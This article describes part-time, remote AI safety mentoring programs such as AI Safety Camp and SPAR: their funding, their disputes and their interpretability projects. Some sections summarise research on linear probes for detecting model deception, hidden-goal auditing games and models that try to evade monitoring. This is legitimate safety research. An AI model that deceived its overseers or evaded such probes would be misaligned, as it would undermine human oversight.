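# Part-time and remote mentored AI safety programs and their interpretability projects

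## What mentored research programs are and why newcomers do interpretability in them

In mentored AI safety research programs, newcomers do a research project under someone more experienced for a fixed period, usually about three months. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, calls these programs the most common route into a research role for people from outside the field.

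AI Safety Camp, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) and Apart Research all take people who work part-time and from home. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) is full-time and in person, but its projects last about as many weeks as SPAR's and cover some of the same topics, so comparing the two may show what difference the extra hours and shared office make. All four have produced interpretability research, which explains a neural network's behavior by examining its internal computations.

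### Too few supervisors

*Proposal for the AI Safety Research Camp* (Remmelt, 2018) identified the small number of experts available to train newcomers as the bottleneck, so the organizers of the first AI Safety Camp planned to use the experts' time sparingly. An advisor would spend one or two sessions of several hours on the project proposals and about as long on the draft papers, and the teams would do the rest themselves. The organizers found even this much help hard to get. Linsefors, one of the organizers, later recounted that many senior researchers were slow to answer emails. If the organizers waited until the teams had topics, the answers might come too late, but if they wrote earlier, they would end up asking people who specialized in something else.

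The shortage has continued since the camp's early years. MATS, a full-time fellowship, is the standard of comparison for these programs. Larkin describes it as the largest and best known, and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives its size as about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They reported that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality drops, so organizations mostly hire people who need little supervision. They trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague who has, more than publications. A newcomer therefore needs an established researcher's endorsement, and needs some of that researcher's time to earn it. Programs allocate this limited time, which is why employers treat them as hiring pipelines. MATS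 has an interest in this conclusion and presents the interviews as impressions rather than measurements, but the camp's organizers had described much the same problem seven years earlier.

Many people apply to these programs. SPAR alone gets more than 2,000 applicants per round, according to the job advertisement *Head of SPAR*. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, by an independent researcher who interviewed some of the camp's participants and mentors, gives an older, rougher estimate that more than 2,000 people in total wanted to try alignment research, assuming 10 to 20% of them had applied to the camp. Either that estimate was low or the number has grown a lot since.

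Many newcomers cannot spend three months in London or Berkeley. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* invites applicants ranging from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, who have studies or jobs to keep up. AI Safety Camp makes a similar case to its donors, citing newcomers from law and hardware design and from places such as India.

### Mentors, participants and projects

A participant is the newcomer who does the research. SPAR calls participants mentees, Apart calls them fellows, and AI Safety Camp calls them team members. A mentor is the more experienced person who proposes or supervises the work. LASR Labs calls mentors supervisors. AI Safety Camp also has project leads, who propose a project and run its team. A lead needs some research experience but is not necessarily senior. A project is a question narrow enough to answer before the program ends, and it usually results in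 something other people can read, such as a paper or a blog post.

Participants get very different amounts of mentoring. Nanda (2025), a regular mentor at MATS, writes in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* that he was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made. He says a mentor can, for example, press a participant to drop an unproductive research direction. The participants interviewed for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* found their mentors much less important. Most mentors put in little time, and in those cases the team made the decisions while the mentor gave occasional advice and proofread the final report.

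The programs differ in hours, location and who picks the participants. Total hours vary widely even among "three-month programs". SPAR asks for 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, or roughly 65 to 260 hours in all. The camp's older editions took about 100 hours. LASR Labs runs full-time for thirteen weeks, or about 520 hours, which is eight times SPAR's minimum.

Remmelt expected teams to explore a question well enough online but thought that finishing a project would take intensive work in one room. Participants later told the interviewer for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* that they would probably prefer the remote version. This is weak evidence about which works better, since they had not tried both, but it suggests that they did not much mind working apart.

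Project leads choose the participants at AI Safety Camp, and individual mentors choose them at SPAR. Apart finds its fellows through weekend hackathons. LASR Labs assesses and interviews applicants itself before forming teams.

### What interpretability researchers look at

Engineers design the process that trains a neural network, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network ends up using, and in nearly all cases they do not know what it is. Interpretability researchers try to find out. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a practical standard for success: someone understands a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, or to achieve some other goal such as controlling it. ("Mechanistic" marks off this kind of work from older methods that mainly ask which inputs influenced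 a single decision.)

One of Nanda's exercises for beginners is small enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. It uses GPT-2 Small, an old language model that runs on a laptop. Text passes through the model's twelve layers in turn, and after each layer the model holds a list of 768 numbers for every word or piece of a word. These numbers are its **activations**. The beginner has a chatbot write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2 Small, records the activations $h$ at a middle layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

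$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{happy}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{sad}})$$

The result $v$ is a direction in a 768-dimensional space. If activations for happy texts in general lie further along $v$ than activations for sad ones, then happiness is a **feature**, a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction. The beginner can then add $v$ to the activations while the model writes and have another model rate how happy the output is. A rise in the ratings is evidence that the direction influences what the model writes, which a difference in averages alone could not show.

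A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that tests only whether the activations carry a given piece of information. It learns from labeled examples a weight for each of the 768 numbers, plus a constant. The probability that a text is happy is then $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the probe also does well on new texts, the activations carry that information. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called boring but effective. Sharkey and colleagues point out, however, that probes detect correlations and that their results depend a good deal on the choice of data. For example, if all the happy prompts and none of the others ended in exclamation marks, a probe that detected only exclamation marks would get a perfect score.

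With a probe the researcher has to know in advance what to look for. The obvious alternative is to inspect the network's neurons one at a time, but a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is an attempt to pull these apart without labels. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation list as a sum of a few units, called latents, out of many thousands:

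$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

Here $z$ holds the strengths of the latents, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. In the standard version, training minimizes $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero for any given text. A researcher then collects the texts on which one latent is strongest and guesses what it stands for. For example, the texts might all be about birthdays. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature, but they still need to test the guess separately, because breaking a network into parts and describing them does not confirm the description.

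### Why the work fits into a few months

Nanda thinks interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone because teaching material is plentiful, the work needs little computing power, and results come back fast. He calls himself "incredibly biased", but the happiness exercise supports his view, since GPT-2 Small processes its 64 short prompts in seconds. Larger models with public weights, such as the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families he suggested in September 2025, are free to download. Beginners need to know how to use an SAE but don't need to train one. ARENA, a technical bootcamp in London, has a public curriculum that includes a tutorial Nanda recommends on coding a small language model from scratch.

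Fast experiments matter most. Nanda wants beginners to produce a new plot every few minutes when the experiments allow it, and to change approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. Someone who must train a large model for a week per experiment gets perhaps a dozen attempts in a program.

Interpretability also meets the conditions that Remmelt set for camp projects in 2018. A project had to be feasible in a short time, close to existing work, and divisible among several people. In a study of probes, for example, one person can write the prompts while another trains probes at different layers and a third repeats the experiment on a second model.

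It is less clear how far this applies at ten hours a week. Nanda reports that complete newcomers in his MATS group often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months, but they work full-time and he is their mentor. He suggests spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and then moving to longer work in sprints of one or two weeks. If he means full-time weeks, the preparation alone takes about 240 to 320 hours, while SPAR's most committed participants have about 260 hours in total. So part-time participants must either arrive knowing the basics or skip some of them, and in both cases they will probably need to get the research question from somebody else. Nanda recommends that beginners borrow a question from a mentor or extend an existing paper, because research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth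 asking, takes years to learn.

### Where the fit fails

Borrowed questions and short deadlines have drawbacks. Remmelt conceded at the outset that the format would favor incremental research, but argued that the newcomers could take larger risks later. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* adds that the fixed length is more of a problem here than the short length. Every subfield has easy projects, but a fixed end date rules out projects of unpredictable duration, including much conceptual work.

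Newcomers to interpretability are at particular risk of following research fashions. Lines of work become popular for a year or so and then run into their limits, so a newcomer who learns from published papers may take one up just as other researchers are leaving it. By September 2025, Nanda put incremental work on SAEs in this category, including some of his own papers. He meant small changes to the architecture and projects motivated only by trying SAEs on a new task. He still recommends SAEs for exploring phenomena that are not yet understood. Programs make the lag a little worse because mentors choose projects well before participants start. For SPAR's spring 2026 round, mentors had to apply by December 5, 2025, and the research period ended in mid-May.

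Interpretability experiments are quick, which makes the field attractive but also makes it easy to be wrong. It takes minutes to make a plot that seems to confirm a hunch, and much longer to rule out other explanations. Nanda warns that novices often become confident in their ideas well before they can tell when an idea is bad. He would rather see a carefully analyzed negative result than a poorly supported positive one, but a participant with three weeks left and a public presentation ahead has reasons to prefer the positive one.

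Automation may weaken the case further. The people MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years, and Nanda noted in 2025 that simple AI agents could already solve some "auditing games", in which the player must find a goal that researchers have hidden in a model. A newcomer can contribute in the first month by running many small experiments quickly. If agents take over that work, newcomers will be left with choosing the question and checking the answer, and part-time programs have the least time for these.

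### From the 2018 camp to the 2026 rounds

In November 2017, Linsefors went to a conference in London looking for people to do safety research with. Within a few months, she and four others had a plan for the first camp. They expected to run a small pilot, but they received 32 applications and booked a whole hostel in Gran Canaria. Five teams met there in April 2018 after about six weeks of online preparation. Their four subject areas were agent foundations (the theory of idealized decision-makers), machine learning safety, policy and strategy, and human values; interpretability was not a separate area. A second camp followed in Prague that October.

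SPAR began as a student project, which an early SPAR announcement credited to groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford. *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024) announced that Kairos, a new organization that builds up the AI safety field, would run SPAR from the round that opened in February 2025. LASR Labs teams were publishing by 2023.

In 2026 the programs ran through most of the year. AI Safety Camp held its eleventh edition entirely online from January to April. SPAR ran from February 16 to May 16 with more than 130 projects, its largest round yet. LASR Labs had a summer cohort in London from July 20 to October 16. Apart scheduled a hackathon for November 6 to 8, according to Larkin. AI Safety Camp took applications for its next teams from November 13 to 29, and LASR Labs' next cohort starts on January 11, 2027.

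## AI Safety Camp: online teams built around a project lead

AI Safety Camp's organizers assume that nobody yet knows which approach to AI safety is right. Some researchers expect that getting an AI to follow human wishes will be fairly easy. Others think it is impossible and that nobody should build such systems. The camp hosts projects based on both views and on most views in between. In *11th edition*, the web page for the 2026 round, the organizers say that every project has a plausible theory of change (an account of how the work would reduce the danger), but only "under some reasonable assumptions". Applicants have to decide whether they share those assumptions.

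Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, defended this policy in early 2024 in the discussion of a fundraising appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. She thinks there is a significant chance that the solution is something nobody has thought of yet, and that people will only find it if they can follow their own ideas without anyone curating from above. If she is right, a low bar for entry costs little, provided each attempt is cheap. She agrees that the camp's participants are less talented on average than those at MATS. But after MATS has taken the best people, she argues, there are still dozens who could mentor and hundreds worth mentoring. She adds that some camp participants get into MATS later, which she takes as proof that the camp helps people whom MATS does not yet recognize. (They may also have improved at the camp, which would be a different point in its favor.)

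The attempts require few resources because everyone works from home, alongside a job or degree, and the camp does not depend on senior researchers' time.

### From a project idea to a team

The organizers first look for people with projects. In *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, the call for the 2026 edition, they said applicants were qualified if they had finished a year of a PhD, a safety research program or an internship at a safety organization, and that other research experience could count too. To lead a campaign to stop AI development, an applicant needed to have overseen similar work or have a solid plan for recruiting someone who had. The project idea did not have to be original, but the lead had to understand it and know why it was worth pursuing.

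Vetting mostly consists of helping applicants improve their proposals. Everyone who applied by September 28, 2025 got at least one call with an organizer. Organizers, former leads and a few trusted outsiders commented on the drafts, and applicants had until October 19 to revise them. The organizers then judged only the revised version. This feedback takes more staff time than anything else and is the camp's biggest bottleneck, according to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. For the 2024 edition, the organizers rejected a third of the proposals to stop or restrict AI and a fifth of the rest. They were working unpaid at the time and said they had been less selective than they wanted to be.

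The organizers published the accepted proposals on November 1, and applicants had until November 23 to apply to particular projects or to all of them with one form. The project leads then read the applications, interviewed promising applicants and chose their teams by December 21. After an opening weekend, the teams worked for fourteen weeks, from January 12 to April 19, 2026. The required 10 hours a week came to about 140 hours in total. Teams met weekly and otherwise chose their own hours, and the lead had to put in at least as much time as everyone else. The organizers planned final presentations at an online conference in late April. Some teams continue afterwards, but the organizers advise people not to commit to this before they know whether the team works well together.

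### Why the camp moved to project leads

The organizers used to choose the participants themselves, which took more of their time than any other part of running the camp. They explain in *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that reviewers often could not tell whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills. A project lead usually knows whom they would want to work with for three months. Around the eighth edition, in 2023, the organizers therefore moved to the present model, in which the lead writes the questions for applicants and chooses the participants.

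Linsefors herself raised the concern that inexperienced leads would be guiding inexperienced participants. She argues that a lead does not have to be a mentor. The lead has to propose a project, write a plan and run it, which she considers much easier than mentoring someone in general. The organizers check the plan in advance, and the hours the lead works each week make up for much of the missing experience. Leads agree to this because they get help with a project they already wanted to do. This is a sensible way around the shortage of supervisors, though participants probably learn less about which questions are worth asking than they would from a senior researcher.

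The model let the camp grow quickly. The first eight editions had 251 participants in 74 teams, an average of about 31 people per edition. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* records fourteen teams in the eighth edition, which had about 52 people by one critic's count. The organizers published two figures for the ninth edition, in 2024. Their fundraising appeal, written as the camp was starting, gives 130 participants in 26 projects, while *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* gives 159 participants. The second figure is better because it was published after the camp ended. The difference of 29 equals the number of projects the camp had advertised, so the first count may have left out the project leads.

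AI Safety Camp received nearly the same number of team applications for 2023 (219) and 2024 (222). It grew by accepting a larger share of them, roughly a quarter for 2023 and well over half for 2024. The 11th edition, in 2026, had 27 projects.

### Frozen salaries

The ninth edition was the largest so far, but it had the smallest staff because the camp had run out of money. Some of its earlier grants had come from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The organizers set aside $255,000 in case FTX's creditors demanded it back. In June 2023 they froze a year of salary for three people. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and her fellow organizer Remmelt Ellen decided to run one more edition as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it was earmarked for participants' stipends.

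The organizers asked for at least $28,000 to keep the program running in some form. A budget version would cost $58,000, nearly all of it to pay two organizers for four months, and teams would not have continuous support after they started. A normal version would cost $313,000, including $185,000 for stipends. The appeal raised just enough to pay the two organizers for a tenth edition.

Ellen gave several reasons why Open Philanthropy, the field's largest grant-maker, was not funding the camp. Its programs favored university courses and young people it considered highly promising, so the camp had not applied to them. In early 2023, Open Philanthropy had turned down a short request to replace the frozen FTX money. Ellen had also criticized it online for supporting AI companies, and conceded that this had not helped.

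Since then, the camp has raised its funding year by year. Ellen asked for $300,000 for 2026 in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* and raised $45,115. He estimated that $40,000 was enough for 25 projects, close to the 27 that the camp hosted, but that stipends for everyone would take the full $300,000. For the 12th edition, the camp asked for $126,000 to cover basic costs, and for $180,000 if it was to plan further ahead and look for another organizer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match up to $90,000 of donations made by the end of March 2026.

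### The dispute over quality

Some funders had doubts about the research itself. Oliver Habryka evaluated the plans for the 2023 camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported earlier editions. He reviewed each lead and project and was unexcited about almost all of them. He considered funding only the few he liked, decided there were too few, and recommended against a grant. He still thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps, but the new leads seemed to him markedly worse, so he did not think he could predict much about the camp's future from its past record.

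Habryka and Linsefors disagree mainly about how well anyone can judge a research direction in advance. If an experienced evaluator can, a camp that accepts four out of five proposals wastes many people's time, but if nobody can, Habryka's lack of excitement is weak evidence. Linsefors replied that participants are adults who can read a project plan and decide for themselves. This is less convincing for newcomers, who are least able to spot a bad plan. One participant in the previous edition told the organizers that they regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere. Neither proposed a test, though the camp publishes its proposals every year and someone could rank them before the results come in.

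Another critic, a researcher commenting on the appeal, looked at the camp's publications. Only two of the papers it listed were published after 2021. One appeared in what he called a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He thought this was poor for a program of that size, and suspected newer and more prestigious programs were now getting the best applicants.

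A defender in the same discussion pointed out that the list had only eight papers. Six were from the four years from 2018 to 2021 and two were from the next two years, or 1.5 a year and then 1 a year. These numbers are too small to show a decline, especially since papers from the latest camps might not have been published yet, but they do show that the camp had never produced many papers. The organizers replied that they had never tried to. They counted about 50 outputs including blog posts, and said that much of the most valued safety research first appeared outside journals and that most of the camp's value was in what participants learn.

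The critic answered that peer review is a basic check that work is new, clearly written and above some minimum standard, and that interpretability was becoming a field where such a check is meaningful. He also judged one team's blog post slightly weaker than one of his own, though he estimated that the team's post had taken 24 person-weeks and his had taken nine. A member of the team thought their post had taken 12 to 15, and added that they were beginners working about ten hours a week.

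The best evidence for the defenders is what some participants did next. The same defender had joined the sixth edition, in 2021–22, where his team studied modularity, the tendency of some networks to divide into parts that work fairly independently. By his account the camp got him into the field, the team's first follow-up grant was $125,000, and the work still influenced research at Apollo Research, a safety organization where he later worked. The organizers eventually found six alumni at Apollo, including both co-founders. But this edition had established mentors and came before the change that worried Habryka. The defender had looked at the 2024 projects only briefly. He was surprised to find them no worse on average than those of his own year. He had also just donated €5,000 to the camp, so he was hardly neutral. (The camp commissioned an assessment of its effect on careers from Arb Research,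 and people in the discussion disagreed about how far to trust a study that the camp had paid for.)

The most bitter part of the argument was about Ellen. He believes that no one can make artificial general intelligence safe, and he had been sharing essays that argue this, including work by Forrest Landry, a former Pentagon engineer. The critic quoted people who had called these essays crankery and asked whether Ellen could tell good research from bad. Another commenter objected that collecting insults from third parties to discredit someone is bad reasoning. Ellen admitted that he should not have shared some of the essays in such a rough state, but said his critics were judging an argument they had not studied by surface impressions. The critic agreed that he did not understand the argument but still put the chance that it was crankery above 90%.

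The question is fair to ask about someone who selects projects, but it has little bearing on the camp's interpretability work. Since 2024 the camp has had two streams, whose coordinators accept projects independently. Ellen takes the projects about stopping or pausing AI. Linsefors ran the other stream in 2024, and an independent researcher named Robert now coordinates the conceptual and technical projects, according to AI Safety Camp's fundraiser for 2026. The doubts matter more for Ellen's own stream, which in 2025 included a project he led himself, with Landry as supervisor, on whether AI can be controlled at all.

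The organizers have since made a small concession to their critics. For the 12th edition, they plan to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously before accepting them.

### Does the model plan ahead?

The tenth edition, in 2025, had five mechanistic interpretability projects. The most careful came from a team of seven who worked on two questions.

In their first study, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model ever chooses a later word in advance and writes toward it. They call this planning, as opposed to improvisation, where the model chooses each word only when it gets there. Researchers at Anthropic had already found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and found the word "rabbit" represented in its activations before it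 began the second line. When they suppressed that representation, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead.

The camp team turned this example into a definition that one can apply to any model with sparse autoencoders. Each latent $f$ in an autoencoder has a direction $d_f$, which the autoencoder adds to the activations when the latent is on. Multiplying this direction by the model's output matrix $W_U$ gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The latent *encodes* a future word $y_m$ if that word is among the highest scores:

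$$y_m \in \text{top}_K(W_U\, d_f)$$

The team then subtracts a multiple of the direction from the activations $h$ at an earlier position and lets the model write on from there:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\, d_f$$

The latent counts as planning only if the very next word changes, at least one word between that word and $y_m$ changes, and $y_m$ disappears from the text. If the latent encodes $y_m$ but has an effect only immediately before $y_m$, the model is improvising.

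Testing every latent would have been impractical. Gemma-2-2B, the small Google model the team used, has 26 layers with about 16,000 latents each, so a prompt with 100 positions would require about 42 million tests (the paper gives 4.2 million, apparently a slip). The team kept only the 20,000 to 30,000 latents that accounted for most of the model's next-word prediction, grouped those that pointed to the same future word, and tested each group as a unit.

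Gemma completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no group of latents met both conditions, so it seems to have improvised, whereas Haiku planned. On programming exercises, Gemma both planned and improvised. In one exercise it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python means writing a "1" near the end of the line. A latent that encodes this "1" was already active at the word "sorted". When the team suppressed the latent, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test.

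Of 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned Gemma had solved, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. If the six failures had been spread at random over the 24 classified exercises, the chance of all six being planning exercises would have been about 1%. But exercises that call for planning may simply be harder. The team's better evidence is a case in which the base model was planning for both the right symbol and a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong one made it write the correct formula. This supports their conclusion that instruction tuning improves a planning ability the base model already has.

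The team's definition of planning left most of the exercises unclassified. It excluded cases where the future word already appeared in the prompt or where suppressing the latent turned the output into nonsense. Both rules are reasonable, but they make the 13-to-11 split a poor measure of how often Gemma plans. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the team also used them on the tuned model.

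### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The same team also examined a weakness in the tool they were relying on. A sparse autoencoder never reproduces the activations exactly, so a researcher who uses one to trace a model's computation has to carry along a remainder $\varepsilon$:

$$h = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

Nobody can label this error term, yet removing it often ruins the model's performance. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, the team studied it with sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". They began by repeating earlier researchers' work on circuits, the small sets of latents and error terms that are supposed to do a task alone. The usual score for a circuit $C$ is

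$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part replaced by its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

The team noticed that this ratio becomes very large when the model is unsure of the answer, because the denominator is then close to zero. They kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences on which the model was confident. The average score of one circuit with about 1,000 parts then fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the sentences and failed almost completely on the others. Other researchers can use this correction whatever the error terms turn out to be. The team did not claim to have refuted the earlier work, because they chose the parts of their circuit with an approximation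 that takes less compute.

When the team removed the error terms from the model's main stream of activations, the circuit stopped working. Restoring a narrow group of latents in the later middle layers repaired it completely. They suggest that a network may build up a feature over several layers, so an autoencoder trained on one layer receives only part of the feature and leaves it in the error term. To test this, they needed a crosscoder, an autoencoder that covers several layers at once. They got stuck training it and published a plan for the experiment instead. They also used linear probes to search the error term for features that combine simpler ones logically (for example, "A and B"), but the results were inconclusive.

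A reader suggested a more mundane explanation. Without the error term, later layers receive activations unlike any in training, and may fail for that reason alone. A team member replied that using the error term from a different sentence shifted the model toward that sentence's verb, so the term must carry some information about the sentence. The two agreed that both explanations could be partly true. The team accurately called its results preliminary and partial. The post is useful to the next person who tries this, partly because it records what did not work.

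### Periods, question marks and a team of 23

A smaller team looked at punctuation, which earlier studies had suggested models use to store information about the preceding text. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer small logic puzzles, such as whether Harry is round given that Harry is tall and tall people are round. They then set activations to zero, one layer at a time. Punctuation was necessary at a layer if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed only the periods and question marks, and sufficient if accuracy survived when they zeroed everything else.

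Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's. The team also copied the activation at the first period of one puzzle into another puzzle and checked whether the model's answer changed to match the sentence that period came from. In DeepSeek this worked about 20% of the time at most layers but about 60% at layer 4. Copying the whole first sentence stopped working at about the same layer, so the model may move the sentence's content to its period there.

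The contrast between the models is striking, but it could come from the training, since the team retrained all of GPT-2's weights and used a lighter method on the two larger models. The question mark is also the last symbol in the example puzzle, and models of this kind compute their answer at the last position, so some of the apparent role of punctuation may be due to its place at the end of the prompt. Zeroing also produces strange effects. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the question mark alone was enough for a good answer, but accuracy fell as the team put more of the other words back while leaving the periods out. The team suggests that the other words "dilute" the question mark, but the model may also not have learned to handle half-erased prompts. The team submitted the paper to AAAI, a large AI conference.

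The largest team had 23 members and the least to show at the end. They wanted to avoid the messiness of language by studying transformers (the type of network behind language models) that process series of numbers, and either predict the next number or work out the differential equation behind the series. In such a case the researcher knows the right answer and can look for it inside the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Via Learning Differential Equations*, the team reported a pattern that resembled the numerical calculation of a derivative, which in its simplest form is

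$$\frac{x_{t+1} - x_t}{\Delta t}$$

One would hope to find this in a network that had learned the equation, but the team called the results intermediate and planned to validate them after the camp.

### Probes for deception

A four-person team worked much faster, starting in January 2025 and submitting a workshop paper by mid-February on whether linear probes can detect deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models of different sizes argue for either a right or a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They then trained a probe on the activations at the end of each argument to tell the two kinds apart.

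On the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes did no better than guessing. On models with 7 billion or more they reached 70 to 80%, and on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model they exceeded 90%. They worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network. The improvement with size is encouraging if it continues, since the dangerous models will be large. However, larger models have longer lists of activations, which give a probe more numbers to work with, and the team identified this length as a key factor.

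To check that the probes were detecting deception and not something that merely goes along with it, the team trained a probe with weights $w$, erased the direction it had found,

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until the probes could only guess. It took about 20 rounds for a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 for two of the larger ones. The team concluded that models represent deception along many directions. But the same result would appear if arguments for wrong answers differed from the others in dozens of small ways, such as vaguer wording, and each new probe picked up another of them. The check cannot tell these possibilities apart.

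The team acknowledged a more basic problem. The models argued for wrong answers because the prompt told them to, which may not be deception in any sense that matters for safety. Researchers are still dealing with this problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) covers eight earlier linear probes that differ mainly in their training data. Some developers presented their probes as deception detectors, although the training data effectively taught the probes to detect lies. One of the eight avoids a flaw that a design like the camp team's could have. Its developers paired truthful and dishonest replies to exactly the same instructions, nearly 130,000 replies in all, so the probe could not succeed by detecting differences in the instructions.

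At the 2026 camp, a team led by Adrians Skapars set out to study when probes fail by testing them on new kinds of data, on inputs designed to fool them, and on models that try to evade monitoring.

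## SPAR: remote projects in which each mentor picks a team

SPAR builds each team around a researcher who already has an agenda and could use help with it, whereas AI Safety Camp builds one around someone with a project idea, who may be fairly new to research. SPAR's organizers gave much the same reasons for this approach in their calls for Summer 2024 and Fall 2025: mentors get more research done and learn to manage people, participants build skills and find out whether research suits them, and both finish with work to show employers.

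A SPAR mentor gives 2 to 10 hours a week and gets help with a project of their own choosing. The camp's first organizers, by contrast, struggled to get a few hours from senior researchers, who gained little in return. Kairos, which now runs SPAR, counted 309 participants on 80 projects in Fall 2025, or about four per project. Four people working ten hours a week put in as many hours as one full-time assistant, but those hours are less useful because the four have to coordinate and most of them are new to research. Mentors therefore benefit only if the team's work is worth more to them than the time they spend supervising it.

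Some mentors evidently find SPAR worth returning to. In the Spring 2026 project list, independent researcher Georg Lange proposed a sequel to his previous SPAR project, and two other mentors proposed to continue work they had begun with earlier participants. These examples cover only mentors who came back, and SPAR does not say how many tried it once and left.

Because SPAR is remote and part-time, mentors and participants can keep their jobs or studies. The Fall 2025 participants lived in 55 countries. According to an earlier SPAR website, people could join several projects at once, and an organizer would step in only if their commitments totaled more than 30 hours a week.

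### From three universities to Kairos

SPAR began as a program for students. The groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford took applications in two waves, one for universities on semesters and one for those on quarters. According to Sett's *SPAR seeks advisors and students for AI safety projects*, the first wave had 18 projects, most of them in alignment research. Mentors were senior graduate students, faculty and professionals, and participants were undergraduates or junior graduate students.

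By the summer of 2024, a small team outside the universities was running SPAR and had opened it to people who were not students. Kairos, which says it looks for programs that can grow quickly when more people become interested in AI safety, took over with the Spring 2025 round. SPAR offered 46 projects in that round, over 80 that fall and 137 in Spring 2026, nearly triple the number a year earlier. SPAR put the last increase at about 50%, which would mean the fall round had closer to 90 projects than 80. It also said it had not lowered its standard for mentors. Some of the growth came from biosecurity, a new area for the program that accounted for 11 of the Spring 2026 projects.

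These figures count projects on offer. Mentors can drop a project if they don't like any of the applicants, and one mentor offered six policy projects in Spring 2026, so fewer than 137 probably went ahead. In January 2026, Kairos expected no other round until the fall.

### How a round works

For Spring 2026, mentors had a month from November 5 to submit a proposal. The project had to fit into three months of part-time work and have a clear theory of change for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. SPAR looked for mentors with at least the research experience of a late PhD student or a MATS fellow, and asked junior graduate students to stay close to their existing research. It announced its decisions ten days after the deadline. The camp spends longer on this stage, which includes calls and revised drafts. SPAR seems to rely more on the mentor's record. This is reasonable if the mentor is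 an active researcher, and it partly explains how SPAR can handle so many projects.

On December 17, SPAR opened applications for participants and published the list of projects. Applicants had until January 14 to answer general questions and a separate set for each project they wanted to join. Many mentors read applications as they came in, so applicants had reason to apply early. In Fall 2025 the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, and people who applied to more projects were more likely to get into one.

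Each mentor decides what to ask applicants, whom to interview and how many people to take. SPAR's staff advertise the project and handle the administration, but they do not choose the participants. The camp's project leads have the same freedom, but SPAR mentors, unlike them, usually know the subject well enough to judge an applicant's technical answers, though this does not mean they can tell who will improve.

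Participants heard back in the first week of February and started their three months of work on the 16th. According to the earlier website, teams were to meet weekly and see their mentor every week or two. SPAR also requires every team to write midterm and final reports, according to *Mentor*, its 2025 notice recruiting mentors. These deadlines matter more in a remote program than in an office, where a mentor would notice sooner that someone was stuck.

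The round ends with Demo Day, an online conference where teams can present posters and short talks. The Fall 2025 event was on December 13, a week before the research period was due to end. It had an hour and a half of posters, an hour of talks and a career fair. Staff from safety organizations attend. SPAR gave out $7,000 in prizes over the previous year. Teams can continue afterwards, and SPAR says that many do.

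### Up to $30,000 per project

SPAR's earlier website stated that participants would not be paid, and the 2025 notice still described SPAR as a volunteer program. But a project can apply for up to $30,000 for research expenses such as computing power and access to commercial models. That is about two thirds of what AI Safety Camp raised for its entire 2026 edition. Giving all 137 SPAR projects the maximum would have required about $4.1 million, so most probably received much less or did not apply.

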